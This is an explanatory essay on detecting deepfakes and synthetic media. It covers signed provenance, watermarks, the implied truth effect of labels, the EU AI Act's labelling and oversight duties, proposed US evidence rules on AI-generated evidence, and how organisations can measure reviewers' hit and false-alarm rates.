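A camera or editing program can attach signed provenance data to a recording. It computes a short code from the file's contents, combines the code with a statement of how and when the file was made, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if the file is changed afterwards, it no longer matches the signed code. The leading standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is publicly called Content Credentials.

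A valid signature shows which device or program signed the file, but it can't show that the scene was genuine. Someone could point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake. Many genuine recordings have no signature because the phone was old or a website removed it during upload. Brinsa adds that someone usually owns the records of a file's history, which gives the owner an advantage.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company puts into its model's output so that its own software can later recognise that output. Anderson told the Boston meeting that every company runs its own system, that no universal check exists and that watermarks will never be completely reliable. People who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

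The forensic scientist Hany Farid has proposed that companies also store a fingerprint of each image they generate. According to Government Technology, a court could then ask OpenAI or Midjourney whether an image was theirs. A "yes" would be strong evidence that the image was generated, but a "no" would mean little, since the image might come from a company that stores no fingerprints, and a simple fingerprint no longer matches after someone crops or compresses the image.

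### What people infer from a missing label

Visible labels can make unlabelled material look more trustworthy. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found this with false news headlines in 2020 and called it the implied truth effect. People said they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines when no headlines carried warnings. When some false headlines did, the figure was 16.1% for those with a warning and 36.2% for those without.

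People who take a missing label as a sign that a clip is real are partly right, because the clip may be less likely to be synthetic without being less likely to be meant to deceive. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 clips are synthetic, of which 90 are harmless and 10 are meant to deceive. If makers label 80 of the harmless clips and none of the deceptive ones, the chance that an unlabelled clip is synthetic falls from 10% to 2.2% (20 in 920). But the chance that it is meant to deceive rises slightly, from 1% (10 in 1,000) to 1.1% (10 in 920).

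Signing genuine recordings makes unsigned genuine ones easier to dismiss as fake. Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment suggests that a false claim of verification can also make people check less. Signatures and labels can still help, but anyone who relies on them needs to know how often genuine files lack a signature and fakes lack a label.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it. It also requires those who use AI to publish deepfakes, or certain texts on matters of public interest, to disclose that they used AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), these transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Reed Smith explains that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act,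 extended the deadline for the marking duty to 2 December 2026.

The Commission published the voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026. Reed Smith reports that it has now been formally recognised as adequate. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance.

Article 50 relies on makers to comply rather than on viewers to spot fakes, and a criminal who clones a voice will not disclose it. Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt in August 2026 that the burden will therefore fall mostly on people who use the tools properly. That is a fair objection to labels as a defence against fraud, but labels may still help with the much larger amount of synthetic material that was not made to deceive.

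Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, not the detection of fakes as such. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, which could cover a program that checks recordings for fabrication. The 2021 draft listed police deepfake detection separately, but legislators later removed that entry. An ordinary online identity check, in which software only confirms that a customer is who they claim to be, falls outside the high-risk category for biometrics.

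The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 14's duties on the listed uses. In November 2025, as part of the Omnibus package, the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, and override it when necessary. This assumes a skill that the experiments rarely find. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people could hardly tell a program's good advice from its bad advice. A reviewer with the legal power to overrule a deepfake detector may therefore add errors.

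For systems that identify people remotely by their biometrics, such as face recognition in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check helps only to the extent that the two people make different mistakes.

### US rules of evidence

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that offers a recording needs only enough evidence that a jury could find it genuine, and a knowledgeable witness can usually provide that. The jury then decides how much to believe the recording.

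Iowa's Supreme Court applied a similar rule in *State v. Amyda*, as Brown (2026) describes in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never recovered the device that made the video, and the defence argued that AI might have produced it. The court upheld the conviction because the defence had offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

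The woman testified about what the video showed, which is more reliable evidence than whether it looked real, though a fabricator with photographs of the room and the tattoo could reproduce both. Judges sometimes catch fakes by eye and ear, but nobody knows how many better fakes have gone unnoticed. In a California housing dispute, a judge noticed a witness's monotone voice, fuzzy face and repeated twitching, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm*.

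False alarms are a risk in court too. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports that defence lawyers have begun to use a "deepfake defense" against legitimate evidence. According to Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), Farid expects it could work against genuine police body-camera footage where people distrust the police.

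The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, decided in May that no amendment on deepfakes was needed yet because few courts had faced the problem, but it has drafted a Rule 901(c) to hold in reserve. Under the draft, anyone who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The side offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness's knowledge would not ordinarily be enough for this because, according to the draft's note, a person with knowledge may mistake a deepfake for the real thing.

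The rule has made little progress since. The committee heard from its expert panel in October, and in late November the draft was still under consideration. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The draft relies less on perception than the current rule does. Its reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of eight facts that could support a challenge, such as missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps or gaps in the record of who held the file. Brinsa points out that a person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the recording. But someone must first suspect the item and look for such facts. If the judge admits the item, the jury may still have to decide whether it is genuine.

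Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts as genuine or synthetic. According to their abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall. They accepted synthetic images and audio too readily and rejected genuine video and text too readily. Legal training made no difference, and participants were most confident about the medium they judged worst.

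The new study used 28 items spread over four media, so its finding that people do worse than chance on video may depend heavily on the few clips chosen. Its finding that legal professionals did no better than other people is more relevant to the rules. The law professor Rebecca Delfino had proposed that judges should decide authenticity because jurors cannot detect deepfakes, but the committee rejected the idea, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. The study suggests that judges would not detect deepfakes any better, but unlike jurors, they can order the parties to produce the original file and hear from experts before the trial.

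Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose that a challenger should need only a specific, articulable reason to believe that AI generated or altered the evidence. The side offering the evidence would then have to prove its authenticity to the judge, who would routinely consider technical screening, provenance and the file's chain of custody. Challengers would have to show less than under the committee's draft, so the proposal should catch more fakes, but it would also make it easier to cast doubt on genuine recordings.

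The committee is also considering a Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. The rule isn't aimed at deepfakes, but it would presumably cover the results of programs that detect them. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain why the program is reliable, and the court would consider whether anyone had validated it in similar circumstances. The court would be right to consider this, because some detectors do badly on unfamiliar generators.

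### What an organisation should measure

An organisation that relies on reviewers needs to know their hit rate and false alarm rate on the material they handle. The usual training quiz doesn't measure these because it uses equal numbers of old fakes and genuine photographs. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of fakes when fakes are rare, as Josephs and colleagues' participants did.

A better test mixes known synthetic items into ordinary work without announcing them, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The test items should come from current generators and pass through the same phone lines, cameras and compression as real cases. Some should be made by someone trying to get past the check. Testers should measure the false alarm rate on genuine customers or callers, because studio recordings may sound more or less real than ordinary phone calls.

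Such a test needs many items when fakes are rare. If one item in a hundred is synthetic, ten reviewers who each judge 1,000 items will see 100 fakes between them. A hit rate of 65% would then have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A false alarm rate of 5%, measured on the other 9,900 items, would have a margin of less than half a point. Each reviewer would have seen only ten fakes, so the test could measure the team's performance but not rank its members fairly. If fakes are much rarer than one in a hundred, the organisation may have to include a higher share of them in the test and accept that hit rates in real work will probably be lower than in the test.

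The organisation can estimate how many real fakes, as opposed to planted ones, are getting through by fully checking a random sample of the cases its reviewers accepted, for example by calling the customers back. If 500 such checks find no fakes, the share of fakes among accepted cases is probably below 0.6%.

The organisation should also record what happens after a flag, because a correct suspicion is of no use if the caller then talks the reviewer out of it, as happened in Hong Kong. Finally, it should compare the reviewers alone, the detection program alone and the two together on the same items. If the reviewers add nothing to the program, their time would be better spent on call-backs.
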